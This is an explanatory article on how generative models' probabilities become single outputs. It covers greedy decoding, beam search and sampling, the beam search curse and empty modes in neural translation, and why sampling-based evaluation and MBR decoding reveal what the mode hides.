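# What a generative model's most probable output hides, and how evaluation by sampling measures it

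## How a generative model's probabilities become one answer

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, code or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Chatbots, machine translation systems and image generators all run on such models. Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution. It assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to one. Given a German sentence, for example, a translation model assigns a probability to every string of words it could return, including good translations, clumsy ones and nonsense.

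Users of a generative model seldom see its probabilities. They see one output, and most published tests also score one output. That output often comes from a search for the mode of the model's distribution, which is its most probable output. The mode can differ sharply from nearly everything the model would produce at random, so a tester who looks only at the mode may misjudge the model.

### From tokens to whole outputs

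Nobody could write the full distribution down as a list. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, takes a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and counts roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of a hundred tokens. A language model therefore works indirectly. Given an input and the beginning of an output, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. The chain rule of probability turns these into the probability of a whole output:

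p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Here x is the input, such as a question or a sentence to translate, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the output, the last of which is a special token that marks the end. The end token lets one distribution cover outputs of every length, including the empty output, whose probability is the chance that the end token comes first. Long outputs have many factors, each at most one, so their probabilities get small quickly. If every token of a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.8, the sentence has a probability of about 1 in 87.

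Many papers call the search for the most probable output maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. The name is loose because a posterior probability, strictly, comes from Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior belief p(y) about the answer by p(x | y), the probability of the input given that answer, and rescales the result. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) traces the term to classifiers that worked this way. A neural translation model parameterises p(y | x) directly, without Bayes' rule or a prior over target sentences. Eikema and Aziz later called the name "a historical accident". The most probable output is also called the mode, and "mode-seeking decoding" covers both MAP decoding and methods that only try to get close to the mode.

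### Search and sampling

Decoding turns the model's probability distribution into one output. The methods fall broadly into search, which looks for a highly probable output, and sampling, which draws one at random.

Greedy decoding, the simplest search, takes the most probable next token at every step and never goes back. It can miss the mode because a probable first token may have only moderately probable continuations. In an example with numbers adapted from *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025), outputs are two tokens long and the vocabulary contains only *a* and *b*. The model gives *ab* a probability of 0.44, *ba* 0.29, *bb* 0.27 and *aa* zero. The mode is *ab*, but outputs that begin with *b* have a total probability of 0.56, so greedy decoding starts with *b*, continues with *a*, and returns *ba*.

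Beam search makes this mistake less likely. It keeps a fixed number of partial outputs, extends each with every token in the vocabulary, and again keeps only the most probable results. In the example, a search with two beams keeps both first tokens and finds *ab*. With a real vocabulary, the search can still discard the beginning of the mode early. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in the survey *Beyond Tokens* that beam search consistently finds more probable outputs than greedy decoding, but neither method guarantees the most probable one. Translation researchers also tend to keep the number of beams small and adjust the score to favour longer outputs, so in practice they aren't searching purely for the mode.

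Ancestral sampling draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text, recomputes the probabilities, and repeats until it draws the end marker. The chance of drawing a particular text y is the product of its token probabilities, which by the chain rule is exactly p(y | x).

Temperature sampling is one of two common adjustments that make the draws less random. It raises each token probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same. Below 1, probable tokens become more likely and improbable ones less likely, and as T approaches zero the method becomes greedy decoding. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives temperature sampling and greedy decoding from a single objective, which balances a high expected score against a term that rewards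 spreading probability across tokens, weighted by the temperature.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a threshold, usually 0.9 to 0.95, and draws only from those. (Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number of tokens instead.) The cutoff is meant to exclude the long tail of implausible tokens. Each has a tiny probability, but Aboulalaâ estimates their combined probability at perhaps 3% per step. At that rate, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to include at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

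Applied to the two-token example, the methods return the three possible outputs this often:

| Method | *ab* (the mode) | *ba* | *bb* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 44% | 29% | 27% |
| Temperature sampling, T = 0.5 | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.55 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| Greedy decoding | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Beam search, two beams | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only the first row reproduces the model's probabilities. In the second row, a lower temperature makes the most probable output rarer, although it is supposed to favour probable outputs. This happens because temperature acts on one token at a time. Karan and Du prove that, in general, lowering the temperature is not the same as sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs. Squaring the three whole-output probabilities and rescaling them would have raised *ab* to 55%.

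The table uses an unrealistically low nucleus threshold to show the effect with only two tokens, but cutting distorts the probabilities of real models too. After each cut, the surviving probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. The scaling is larger at steps where more was cut, so texts that pass through those steps become more likely relative to others. Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, built versions of top-k and nucleus sampling that remove this distortion and tested them on Pythia, a family of open language models. The corrected versions did worse in most settings, so the distortion seems to be part of what helps these methods produce good text.

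For any quantity that varies from output to output, such as length or correctness, the average over even a handful of ancestral samples is an unbiased estimate of the average over the model's whole distribution. More samples reduce the random error, and there is no systematic error to remove. None of the other methods offers this in general, which is a problem for anyone who wants to measure the model. Eikema and Aziz (2021), in *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this for translation by comparing estimates of a similarity score with a reliable value from 1,000 ancestral samples. Estimates from nucleus samples and from beam search outputs both deviated from that value. The mode is even less suitable for estimating an average because it is a single output. Eikema and Aziz had argued in their earlier paper that a very short mode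 does not imply that the model underestimates the average length of a translation.

### Why the most probable output can be one that nobody sees

The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2024) uses a biased coin to show how the most probable output can be unrepresentative. The coin lands heads 60% of the time, and the output is the sequence of results from 100 flips.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. Replacing any head with a tail multiplies the probability by 0.4/0.6, which lowers it. All heads has probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails has probability 0.6⁶⁰ × 0.4⁴⁰, or about 5.9 × 10⁻³⁰, so all heads is about 11 million times more likely. Yet a computer simulating a million runs of 100 flips per second would need about 500 million years, on average, to produce all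 heads once.

The number of sequences explains this. Only one sequence has 100 heads, while about 1.4 × 10²⁸ have exactly 60. Each of those has a tiny probability, but multiplying it by their number gives a total of 8%. Sequences with between 50 and 70 heads hold about 97% of the probability.

So asking for the most probable sequence of coin flips gives a different answer from asking for the most probable number of heads, and people usually have the second question in mind. Yoshida makes the general point that the most probable output need not have the most probable value of a given property. If that property is whether a translation is acceptable, a model's most probable translation can be unacceptable even when almost all of its random samples are acceptable.

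Information theory calls the sequences that do turn up "typical". The surprise of an outcome is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. The average surprise over the whole distribution is its entropy, here 0.971 bits per flip, or 97.1 bits for 100 flips. An outcome is typical if its surprise is within a chosen margin of the entropy. Any sequence with 60 heads has a surprise of 97.1 bits, equal to the entropy, and a margin of 6 bits includes every sequence with 50 to 70 heads. The all-heads sequence is too probable to be typical, with a surprise of only 73.7 bits.

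This is no quirk of the numbers. Let the margin be ε bits per flip. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) gives the standard result that, for any ε, once the sequences are long enough the typical set holds at least 1 − ε of the probability. (Yoshida measures the margin over the whole sequence instead of per symbol, which suits texts of varying length better.)

How well the mode represents a model's outputs depends heavily on their length. With a single coin flip, the mode is also the usual result. With 20 flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, an example from *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026), the mode is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 1,250 runs, while more than half of runs have 13, 14 or 15 heads. Randomness matters too, since a coin that almost always lands heads would give all heads quite often.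 The mode is therefore likely to be a fair summary where a model gives short answers with confidence, and a poor one where outputs are long and many different ones are acceptable.

### Picking an output is a decision

Whether an unrepresentative output is a bad one depends on its purpose, as another of Yoshida's examples shows. A model predicts the next frame of a television programme from a recording with a little visual noise in every frame. A random draw from the model has the usual amount of noise, but the mode is a clean picture, so search gives a better picture than sampling. The result changes if one frame in a thousand drops out and leaves a black screen. If more than a thousand different clean pictures are equally likely to come next, each has a probability below one in a thousand, and the black screen becomes the mode. Search then returns a black screen every time, even though the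 model correctly predicts how often black screens occur.

Decision theory makes the purpose explicit. Let u(y, h) be the value of answering h when the ideal answer is y. The ideal answer is unknown, so one averages u over the model's distribution of possible answers and picks the h with the highest average. (Minimum Bayes risk decoding applies this rule with a measure of similarity as u, and so picks the output that is on average most similar to the model's other samples.)

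If an exact match scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the average score of h is 1 × p(h | x) + 0 × (1 − p(h | x)) = p(h | x), so the best choice is the mode. This justifies MAP decoding wherever all-or-nothing scoring makes sense, as with a multiple-choice question. Such scoring makes little sense for translation, because a translation that differs from the ideal by one comma would score the same as an empty page. Eikema and Aziz also object that exact match gives no credit for a paraphrase.

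Under all-or-nothing scoring, the mode is the best guess whatever the distribution, but other scores may or may not favour it. Suppose someone must predict the sequence of 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If the score depends on getting the number of heads nearly right, all heads is a terrible guess because it misses by 40 on average, while any sequence with 60 heads misses by about 4. If the score counts the positions guessed correctly, all heads is the best guess, with 60 correct on average against 52 for a sequence with 60 heads.

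A single random draw has no such guarantee under any sensible score, and Eikema and Aziz point out that ancestral sampling is not a decision rule. Samples describe the model, but choosing one answer to give a user is a separate task.

### How common single-output evaluation is

Most testing nonetheless uses single-output evaluation, which scores a model on one output per input. In *NOVELTYBENCH*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 67 benchmark papers from two machine learning conferences, COLM 2024 and ICLR 2025, and found that more than 90% evaluated language models on a single or best output. They call such benchmarks "mode-seeking".

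The label fits a benchmark that uses greedy decoding or beam search better than one that draws a single ancestral sample per question. Drawing one sample per question gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average score across the questions, but it can't show how the model's answers to any one question vary.

Testers cannot always choose between greedy decoding and ancestral sampling. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems have abandoned beam search and normally sample with a temperature and a nucleus threshold; DeepSeek gives its settings as a temperature of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.95, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not disclose theirs. Outsiders can no longer change the settings on several leading models. A contributor to *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, notes that the company's reasoning models generally accept no sampling parameters,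 and OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* says that the model ignores temperature, top-p and top-k. Anyone who scores such a model on one output per question cannot request greedy decoding or confirm that the output is an ancestral sample.

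## Exact search in translation and grammar correction

In neural machine translation, searching more thoroughly for the most probable output often produces worse translations. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) named this problem. To explain it, researchers used exact search, which is guaranteed to find a model's most probable output, or mode. They found that the mode of a translation model was often an empty string, while models of the same design trained to correct grammar had usable modes.

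### The beam search curse

Most of these experiments measure quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human reference, and penalizes translations that are too short.

In older, statistical translation systems, widening the beam usually raised BLEU or at worst left it unchanged. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested wider beams in neural systems for eight language pairs. Quality peaked at a beam size between 4 (for Czech to English) and about 30 (for English to Romanian), then fell in almost every case. Dividing each candidate's score by its length reduced the decline and moved the best beam size to between 30 and 50, but quality still dropped beyond that. It dropped mainly because wide beams returned shorter translations.

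Widening the beam can lower translation quality considerably. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, measured a BLEU of 25.3 for English to German with greedy decoding, 26.1 with a beam of 5 and 21.4 with a beam of 250. Image captioning scores lost nearly all of their gain over greedy decoding at the widest beam, while text summarisation scores, which use a different scale, fell by only about one point.

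The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows how a wide beam can choose a translation that leaves out information. In its example, the English sentence mentions a woman's husband, a former Tory councillor. Greedy decoding gives "Ihr Mann ist ein ehemaliger Stadtrat der Tory", which is clumsy but complete. After "Stadtrat", the model gives "der" a higher probability than stopping, so greedy decoding continues. But the extra words make the whole sentence less probable than the version that stops at "Stadtrat", so a wide beam keeps the shorter version, which doesn't mention the party.

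A search error occurs when the decoder misses the mode, and a model error occurs when the mode is a poor translation. The beam search curse suggests that search errors can hide model errors, because a narrow beam can miss a bad mode and return a better translation. Nobody could check this without knowing the mode.

### Finding the mode with certainty

A sentence has too many possible translations to score each one. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to skip nearly all of them that never skips the mode.

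Their method uses log-probabilities, which turn the product in the chain rule into a sum. The model never gives a token a probability of exactly one, so every token adds a negative number. A partial translation's score can therefore only fall as it grows. The search goes as follows:

1. Run beam search and record the score of its translation as a lower bound. The mode must score at least this much.
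2. Starting from nothing, add one token at a time, following one branch to its end before trying the next (a depth-first search). At each point, try the end token first.
3. If a partial translation's score falls below the bound, discard it, along with every translation that begins with it.
4. If a complete translation beats the bound, record it and raise the bound to its score.
5. When no branches remain, the best recorded translation is the mode.

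Step 3 never discards the highest-scoring translation, because extending a beginning only lowers its score, and every discarded beginning already scores lower than a complete translation the search has found. Beam search does not have this guarantee.

The two-token model described earlier, which gives *ab* a probability of 0.44, *ba* 0.29 and *bb* 0.27, illustrates the search. Suppose a greedy first pass returns *ba*, which sets the bound at 0.29. The beginning *a* has a probability of 0.44, which is above the bound, so the search continues from there, finds *ab* and raises the bound to 0.44. The search must also continue from *b*, which has a probability of 0.56, but *ba* and *bb* both fall below the new bound, so *ab* is the mode.

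The search finishes in practice because only a limited number of beginnings can have probabilities above the bound. The probabilities of all beginnings of a given length add up to at most one, so if the bound is 1 in 8,000, at most 8,000 beginnings of any one length can lie above it. Even so, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Digging Errors in NMT*, found exact search ten to twenty times slower than beam search. Researchers use it to study models, and nobody proposes it for everyday translation.

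### Half of the modes were empty

Stahlberg and Byrne applied the method to all 2,169 sentences of a standard English–German news test, WMT15. Their model was a Transformer, the neural network design that most language models now use.

| Decoding | BLEU | Output length relative to reference | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
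| Beam search, beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation, or mode, was empty for 51.8% of sentences. Beam search with a beam of 10 missed the mode for 57.7% of sentences, but most of these misses were fortunate because they avoided an empty translation. It never returned an empty output, and when the mode contained any words, it found the mode about seven times out of eight. A beam of 100 took ten times as long and still missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences.

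Other models had the same problem. Two older kinds of network had empty modes for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences, and a larger, carefully tuned Transformer that scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search had them for 25.8%. Longer sentences were much more likely to have empty modes, as the coin-flipping example would suggest. With the base model, nearly every source sentence of more than 40 tokens had one.

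Stahlberg and Byrne then tested whether the empty string was an isolated fault by requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. The outputs clustered between 30% and 50% of the source length. The model was biased towards short translations in general, and the empty string was only the extreme case.

Exact search did better when the length of the translation was fixed exactly. When it could consider only translations as long as the one from beam search, it scored 37.0 BLEU, the same as beam search. With the length of the human reference, it scored 37.9. So the most probable translation of a suitable length was as good as the one from beam search, and the problem was in comparing translations of different lengths. These runs were slow, though, and cover only 48.3% of the test set. That part was evidently easier, since beam search scored 37.0 on it and 30.3 on the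 whole set, while unrestricted exact search scored 27.2 and 2.1. The finding may not hold for the long sentences, where the modes were worst.

Dividing scores by length, the usual remedy, raised exact search to 36.4 on the same sentences, still below plain beam search. Stahlberg and Byrne also objected that the division has no justification in probability theory. They concluded that the models fail badly at adequacy, that is, at conveying what the source says, and that translation systems depend on "just the right amount of beam search errors".

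The experiment supports that conclusion about the mode but doesn't show that the rest of the distribution is equally bad. Yan and colleagues extended exact search to find the ten most probable outputs, and listed them for an English sentence about two sets of lights standing close together. The empty string comes first with a log-probability of −9.04, or about 1 in 8,400. The other nine have log-probabilities from −10.13 to −11.39. Two stop halfway, but seven are complete German translations that differ from one another by a word or two.

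The seven complete translations are together about 1.3 times as probable as the empty string, though each is less probable on its own. All ten outputs hold only about 0.03% of the probability, so the list leaves out nearly everything the model would produce at random. Translation models rarely produce an empty string when sampled. Yan and colleagues object to scoring a model by its mode because two models may both have empty modes while the next most probable outputs are good translations in one and bad ones in the other. A test of the mode alone would rate them the same.

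However, their own test partly supports Stahlberg and Byrne. They checked whether a model gives better translations higher probabilities. Among 200 random samples, it did so clearly better than chance, but a standard Transformer's ordering of the ten most probable outputs was close to random, so its probabilities were little help in choosing among them.

### Why an empty translation can win

Models give empty translations appreciable probability even though the training data contained none. Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) identified two causes in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*.

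Label smoothing is one reason a model can score an empty translation above a full one. This common training technique rewards the model for giving the correct token slightly less than full probability and spreading the rest over the vocabulary. The resulting drop in log-probability is small for each token but adds up over a sentence. In one German–English model, label smoothing lowered the average log-probability of each reference token from −0.40 to −0.51, so a translation of twenty tokens scores about −8.0 without smoothing and −10.2 with it. The empty translation, which consists of a single end token, drops only from −8.94 to −9.41, so it outscores the full translation only when smoothing is used.

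Smoothing causes only some of the empty outputs. Shi and colleagues, who used a beam of 512 on 200 sentences rather than exact search, found that 52.5% of German–English outputs were empty with smoothing and 43% without it. The other cause is that every sentence, long or short, ends with the same end token. The model learns to make that token probable at many positions, which also raises its probability at the first position, where it never occurs in training. This effect is larger when the length of a translation is hard to predict. Between Chinese and Japanese, where lengths were more predictable, at most 3% of outputs were empty.

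Shi and colleagues tested this explanation by filtering the English–German training data, keeping only pairs with the most frequent target lengths for each source length. With no label smoothing, the share of empty outputs fell from 42.5% to 20% under a mild filter, and to 1% under a stricter one. Giving each sentence length its own end token cut the German–English share from 52.5% to 2.5%. Even then, translations from the wide beam were about a quarter shorter than the references, so some bias towards short outputs remained.

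Wide beams also expose faults unrelated to length. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found that in 1.1% to 2.0% of the pairs in two standard training sets, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source sentence. Models trained on these pairs assign a low probability to starting a copy but, after about three copied tokens, a probability near 1 to continuing it. A narrow beam therefore drops the copy at its improbable first word, while a wide one keeps it long enough for the later, nearly certain words to make it the highest-scoring output. When Ott and colleagues added copies to 1% of a clean training set, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) links the beam search curse to another fault in multilingual models, which return text in the wrong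 language more often as the beam widens.

The share of empty modes is thus sensitive to details of training that users would barely notice. Yan and colleagues trained several English–German models and compared their modes with their ordinary beam search outputs:

| Training | Empty modes | BLEU with beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with label smoothing | 64.7% | 27.2 |
| Without label smoothing | 34.9% | 26.8 |
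| With added machine translations of the training sentences | 0.9% | 28.1 |

Empty modes almost vanished in the last row, but the translations people would have received improved by less than a point. Machine translations tend to vary less than human ones. This may be why they helped, since they gave the model fewer ways to translate the same sentence.

### Grammar correction: a mode worth having

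If the variety among good translations causes the problem, it should be less severe in a task with fewer acceptable outputs. Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022), in *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, tested this by comparing translation with grammatical error correction, using the same Transformer design for both, with 121 million parameters and no label smoothing.

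Intrinsic uncertainty, also called task ambiguity, is the number of different acceptable outputs for an input. It differs from a model's uncertainty about the right answer. Stahlberg (2022), in a talk called *Tackling Intrinsic Uncertainty with SCONES*, illustrated the difference with a sentence about software updates for the Pixel phone. In English, both "will receive updates" and "gets updates" are correct. A model translating into German may also be uncertain whether to use "der Pixel" or "das Pixel", but because it hasn't learned which gender the name takes.

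To measure task ambiguity, Stahlberg and colleagues used test sets in which several people had written a reference for the same input. Their score, u, is the average edit distance between two references divided by the average length of a reference:

u = (average edit distance between pairs of references) / (average reference length)

The edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. Suppose three translators write "The meeting starts at noon", "The meeting begins at noon" and "At noon the meeting begins". If we count whole words and ignore capitals, the first two differ by 1 edit, the first and third by 5, and the second and third by 4. The average is 10/3, and dividing it by the sentence length of five words gives a u of about 0.67. Now suppose three people correct "The meeting start at noon". Two write "starts" and one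 writes "started". The distances are 0, 1 and 1, so u is about 0.13.

As the example shows, changing the word order raises u a great deal even when the meaning stays the same. Stahlberg and colleagues intended this, because a model must divide its probability among differently worded outputs even when they mean the same thing. On real test sets, u was higher for translation than for grammar correction at every sentence length, and it rose with length in both tasks.

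The two tasks behaved very differently under search:

| | Translation | Grammar correction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of wider beams on quality | Peaks at a beam of 4, then falls sharply | Levels off at a beam of about 10 |
| Sentences where beam search missed the mode | More than 20%, even with a beam of 500 | None with beams wider than 10 |
| Sentences where exact search finished within 1,000 steps | About half | Nearly all |
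| Average share of the probability | About 20% for a whole list of outputs | About 40% for the single best output |

The beam search curse did not appear in grammar correction. With beams wider than 10, the search always returned the exact mode, and correction quality remained stable.

The last row of the table matters most for judging a model by one output. If the mode holds 40% of the probability, two in five random samples will be identical to it. In one grammar test, the ten best outputs from beam search held more than half of the probability for around three quarters of the sentences. Translation models rarely concentrate their probability this much. In an English–French model that Ott and colleagues examined, the outputs of a beam of 200 held 22.4% of the probability, and 10,000 random samples covered only 24.9%. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 samples per sentence from models translating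 between English and German, and these covered less than 10% of the probability on average.

In grammar correction, the mode is a fair summary of what the model would usually produce, though less so for long sentences, where the probability is spread over more outputs. On average, about 60% of samples still differ from the mode in some way.

### How much ambiguity explains

Comparing two tasks can't show that ambiguity is the cause, because the tasks differ in other ways. Stahlberg and colleagues therefore also tested within each task whether more ambiguous sentences caused more problems. They report Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 or −1 when one quantity perfectly predicts the order of another and 0 when it doesn't help predict that order.

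| Correlation of u with | Grammar correction, CoNLL-2014 test | Grammar correction, JFLEG test | English–German translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding missing the mode | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Number of steps exact search needed | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Probability held by the 100 best outputs | −0.23 | −0.51 | −0.53 |

All of these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but with hundreds or thousands of sentences, even a weak correlation can be statistically significant. Those in the first two rows are weak. A correlation of 0.2 means that ambiguity accounts for about 4% of the variation in the rankings (0.2 squared). The correlation with the spread of probability is moderate in two of the three test sets, where the spread accounts for over a quarter of the variation. Some of this may be due to length, since longer sentences have higher values of u and are harder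 to search anyway. Stahlberg and colleagues found the same patterns among sentences of similar length, but the correlations in the table are not adjusted for length.

Measurement error probably weakens the translation figures. The translation test had only two references per sentence, so each value of u comes from a single comparison between two translators, compared with 45 comparisons among the ten references in the CoNLL-2014 test.

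More importantly, none of the three rows measures whether the mode is a good output. The correlations support the claim that ambiguous sentences have flatter distributions and, less firmly, that their modes are harder to find. The paper's title claims that ambiguity determines the adequacy of the mode, and this rests mainly on the contrast between translation and grammar correction. Predictable length could also explain this contrast. A corrected sentence is nearly as long as the original, so there is little uncertainty about where the output should end, and Shi and colleagues had already shown that making lengths more predictable removes most empty outputs.

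*Jam or Cream First?* (Stahlberg and Kumar, 2022) comes closer to isolating the cause by experimenting with artificial languages. It paired real German sentences with English-like translations generated by an older statistical model, sampling at different temperatures to make the translations more or less predictable. Models trained on the more random translations had much worse modes, relative to what beam search returned. This is good evidence that ambiguity in the training data damages the mode. It doesn't settle the question of length, because a higher temperature also made the number of words less predictable.

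The same paper tried to improve the mode. A standard model's next-token probabilities must add up to one, so two equally good next words have to split the probability. Stahlberg and Kumar instead gave each token its own yes-or-no probability, so both words could score close to one. For English to German, exact search with the standard model scored 15.6 BLEU, against 39.4 for beam search with a beam of 4. With the new output layer, exact search scored 37.2.

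This result supports the ambiguity explanation less strongly than it first appears to. The new training method has a setting for how strongly to push down the scores of tokens that are not in the reference, and the good result came from a low setting of 0.2. At a setting of about 1, exact search again returned translations that were too short and did about as badly as the standard model. Removing the competition between good words was therefore not enough by itself. A low setting also raises scores in general, which lightens the penalty on long outputs. The scores no longer add up to one over all translations either, so the highest-scoring output is not a mode in the usual sense, and nobody could draw ancestral samples from the scores as they stand.

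All of these results come from networks that were trained from scratch for one task and are small by current standards. The size of the failure varied a good deal among them. Stahlberg said in a 2022 talk that larger models and more data had reduced the problem without solving it, and Yoshida later found empty modes in LLaMA-7B, a general language model more than fifty times the size of the ones in the grammar experiment. The favorable results for grammar correction may not fully carry over to general language models. When users ask these models to correct a text, they often rewrite more than they need to, which gives them many more ways to complete the task.

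## Sampling from translation models

Empty modes and the beam search curse led many researchers to suspect a basic fault in neural translation models or in their training. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz argued that nearly all of this evidence comes from the mode, or from beam search outputs that approximate it. They therefore sampled translations from the models to examine the rest of the distribution.

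### What 1,000 samples contain

Eikema and Aziz trained Transformers to translate German, Nepali and Sinhala to and from English. The German models were trained on 5.9 million sentence pairs, while the Nepali and Sinhala models had very little data. The main models used no label smoothing. Eikema and Aziz drew 1,000 ancestral samples for each sentence, taken either from a held-out part of the training data or from a standard test set. The Nepali and Sinhala test sets contain a different kind of text from the training data.

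They first checked whether the samples resembled human translations. The samples were about as long as the human references, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. The references generally agreed most with the training data in how often each word appeared and in which words followed one another, either directly or at a distance. The samples came next, and the beam search outputs agreed least.

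So these models had learned roughly how long translations should be, and the search caused much of the shortening. But a model can match the statistics of human translations and still translate badly. For example, a system could answer each German sentence with the human translation of a different one, using each translation once. Over the whole test set, its lengths, words and word order would match the references perfectly, but almost every answer would be wrong.

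The samples also showed how thinly the models spread their probability:

| | Held-out training text, all languages | German test set | Nepali and Sinhala test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability covered by 1,000 samples | 16.4–57.8% | 6.9–9.1% | 0.2–0.9% |
| Sentences for which all 1,000 samples differed | 3.3–37.0% | 41.5–46.7% | 52.1–87.3% |
| Sentences for which the samples included the beam search output | 54.3–92.2% | 44.3–49.3% | 4.8–8.4% |

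Each range covers the different languages and directions. In the last column, the translation a user would have received from beam search almost never appeared in 1,000 random draws. The averages also hide large differences between sentences. In the held-out text, the samples covered nearly all of the probability for some sentences in every language pair and hardly any for others.

Empty translations were rare. Depending on the test set, between 2.8% and 33.3% of sentences had at least one among 1,000 samples, and those sentences had 1.2 on average. At most about one sample in 2,500 was therefore empty on any test set. Eikema and Aziz did not run exact search on their models, and they accepted that the empty string might often be the mode even though it was rarely sampled.

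### Whether the mode is arbitrary

Eikema and Aziz concluded from these results that the most probable translations have so little probability that the mode is "essentially arbitrary". This is plausible, because if thousands of translations have nearly equal probabilities, a small change in training can put a different one first. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the share of empty modes did vary enormously between training methods.

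Although the mode has a low probability, it differs from a random translation in a consistent way. It is too short, whereas a translation picked at random would usually have a normal length. Probabilities are still a useful guide to quality, since beam search uses them to find translations that are much better than the average sample. The thesis *Making the Most of your Model* found that modes were often empty, as Stahlberg and Byrne had, but that the most probable translations of a given length were generally good, without other faults such as repetition. The evidence supports the conclusion that the mode is unrepresentative and that a model's probabilities are a poor way to choose between translations of different lengths.

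### How good a random translation is

Eikema and Aziz measured quality with METEOR, which scores a translation by how well its words match those of a human reference. They compared beam search with the average single sample, the best of 30 samples, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which also chose from 30 samples. The best of 30 is called the oracle because selecting it requires the reference, which no real system has when it translates.

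| METEOR | Beam search | Average sample | MBR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, held-out training text | 23.1 | 18.6 | 22.7 | 26.0 |
| German, test set | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, held-out training text | 32.6 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 39.1 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, test sets | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

An average sample is worse than the beam search output in every row, and far worse on the German test set (23.6 against 37.1). Eikema and Aziz call the samples reasonable, but that description is too favorable for the German test set. Implausible tokens are part of the reason for the lower quality. If each step has a 3% chance of producing one, as Aboulalaâ estimates, over half of all 25-token samples contain at least one.

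These mistakes are part of the model's distribution, so the low score counts against the model as well as the method. It's hard to say how much, because even a perfect model's samples would differ from the reference, just as two human translators' versions differ. Scoring a second human translation would have shown how large a gap to expect, but Eikema and Aziz did not do this.

The oracle scores show that good translations are not rare among the samples. In most settings, the best of 5 to 10 samples beat beam search, though the German test set needed 15 to 25. The oracle scores are an upper limit on what a system could achieve by choosing among the samples, because a practical method has to choose without seeing the reference.

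### How MBR decoding chooses

MBR decoding applies the decision rule described earlier, with similarity as the measure of value. If u(y, h) is the similarity between a possible translation y and a candidate h, it looks for

h* = the h that maximises Σ p(y | x) × u(y, h)

where the sum runs over every possible translation y. Nobody can compute this sum, but an average over S ancestral samples estimates it without bias:

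estimated value of h = (1/S) × [u(y₁, h) + u(y₂, h) + … + u(y_S, h)]

Eikema and Aziz used the same 30 samples both as the candidates and as the translations they compared each candidate with. The samples stand in for the missing reference, so researchers often call them pseudo-references.

An example shows why this avoids empty translations. Suppose a model translates "Der Zug fährt mittags ab" and can produce only four outputs. The empty string has a probability of 0.28, and three good translations have 0.24 each. Each good translation has five words, so we can measure similarity as the share of words that two translations have in common.

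| Candidate | Probability | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Similarity to empty | Expected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The train leaves at noon | 0.24 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.62 |
| B: The train departs at noon | 0.24 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.58 |
| C: The train leaves at midday | 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Empty output | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 |

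The expected similarity of A is 0.24 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) + 0.28 × 0 ≈ 0.62. The empty string is the mode, but it resembles nothing else the model produces, so MBR picks A. Each good translation adds to the scores of the others, so they no longer compete for probability.

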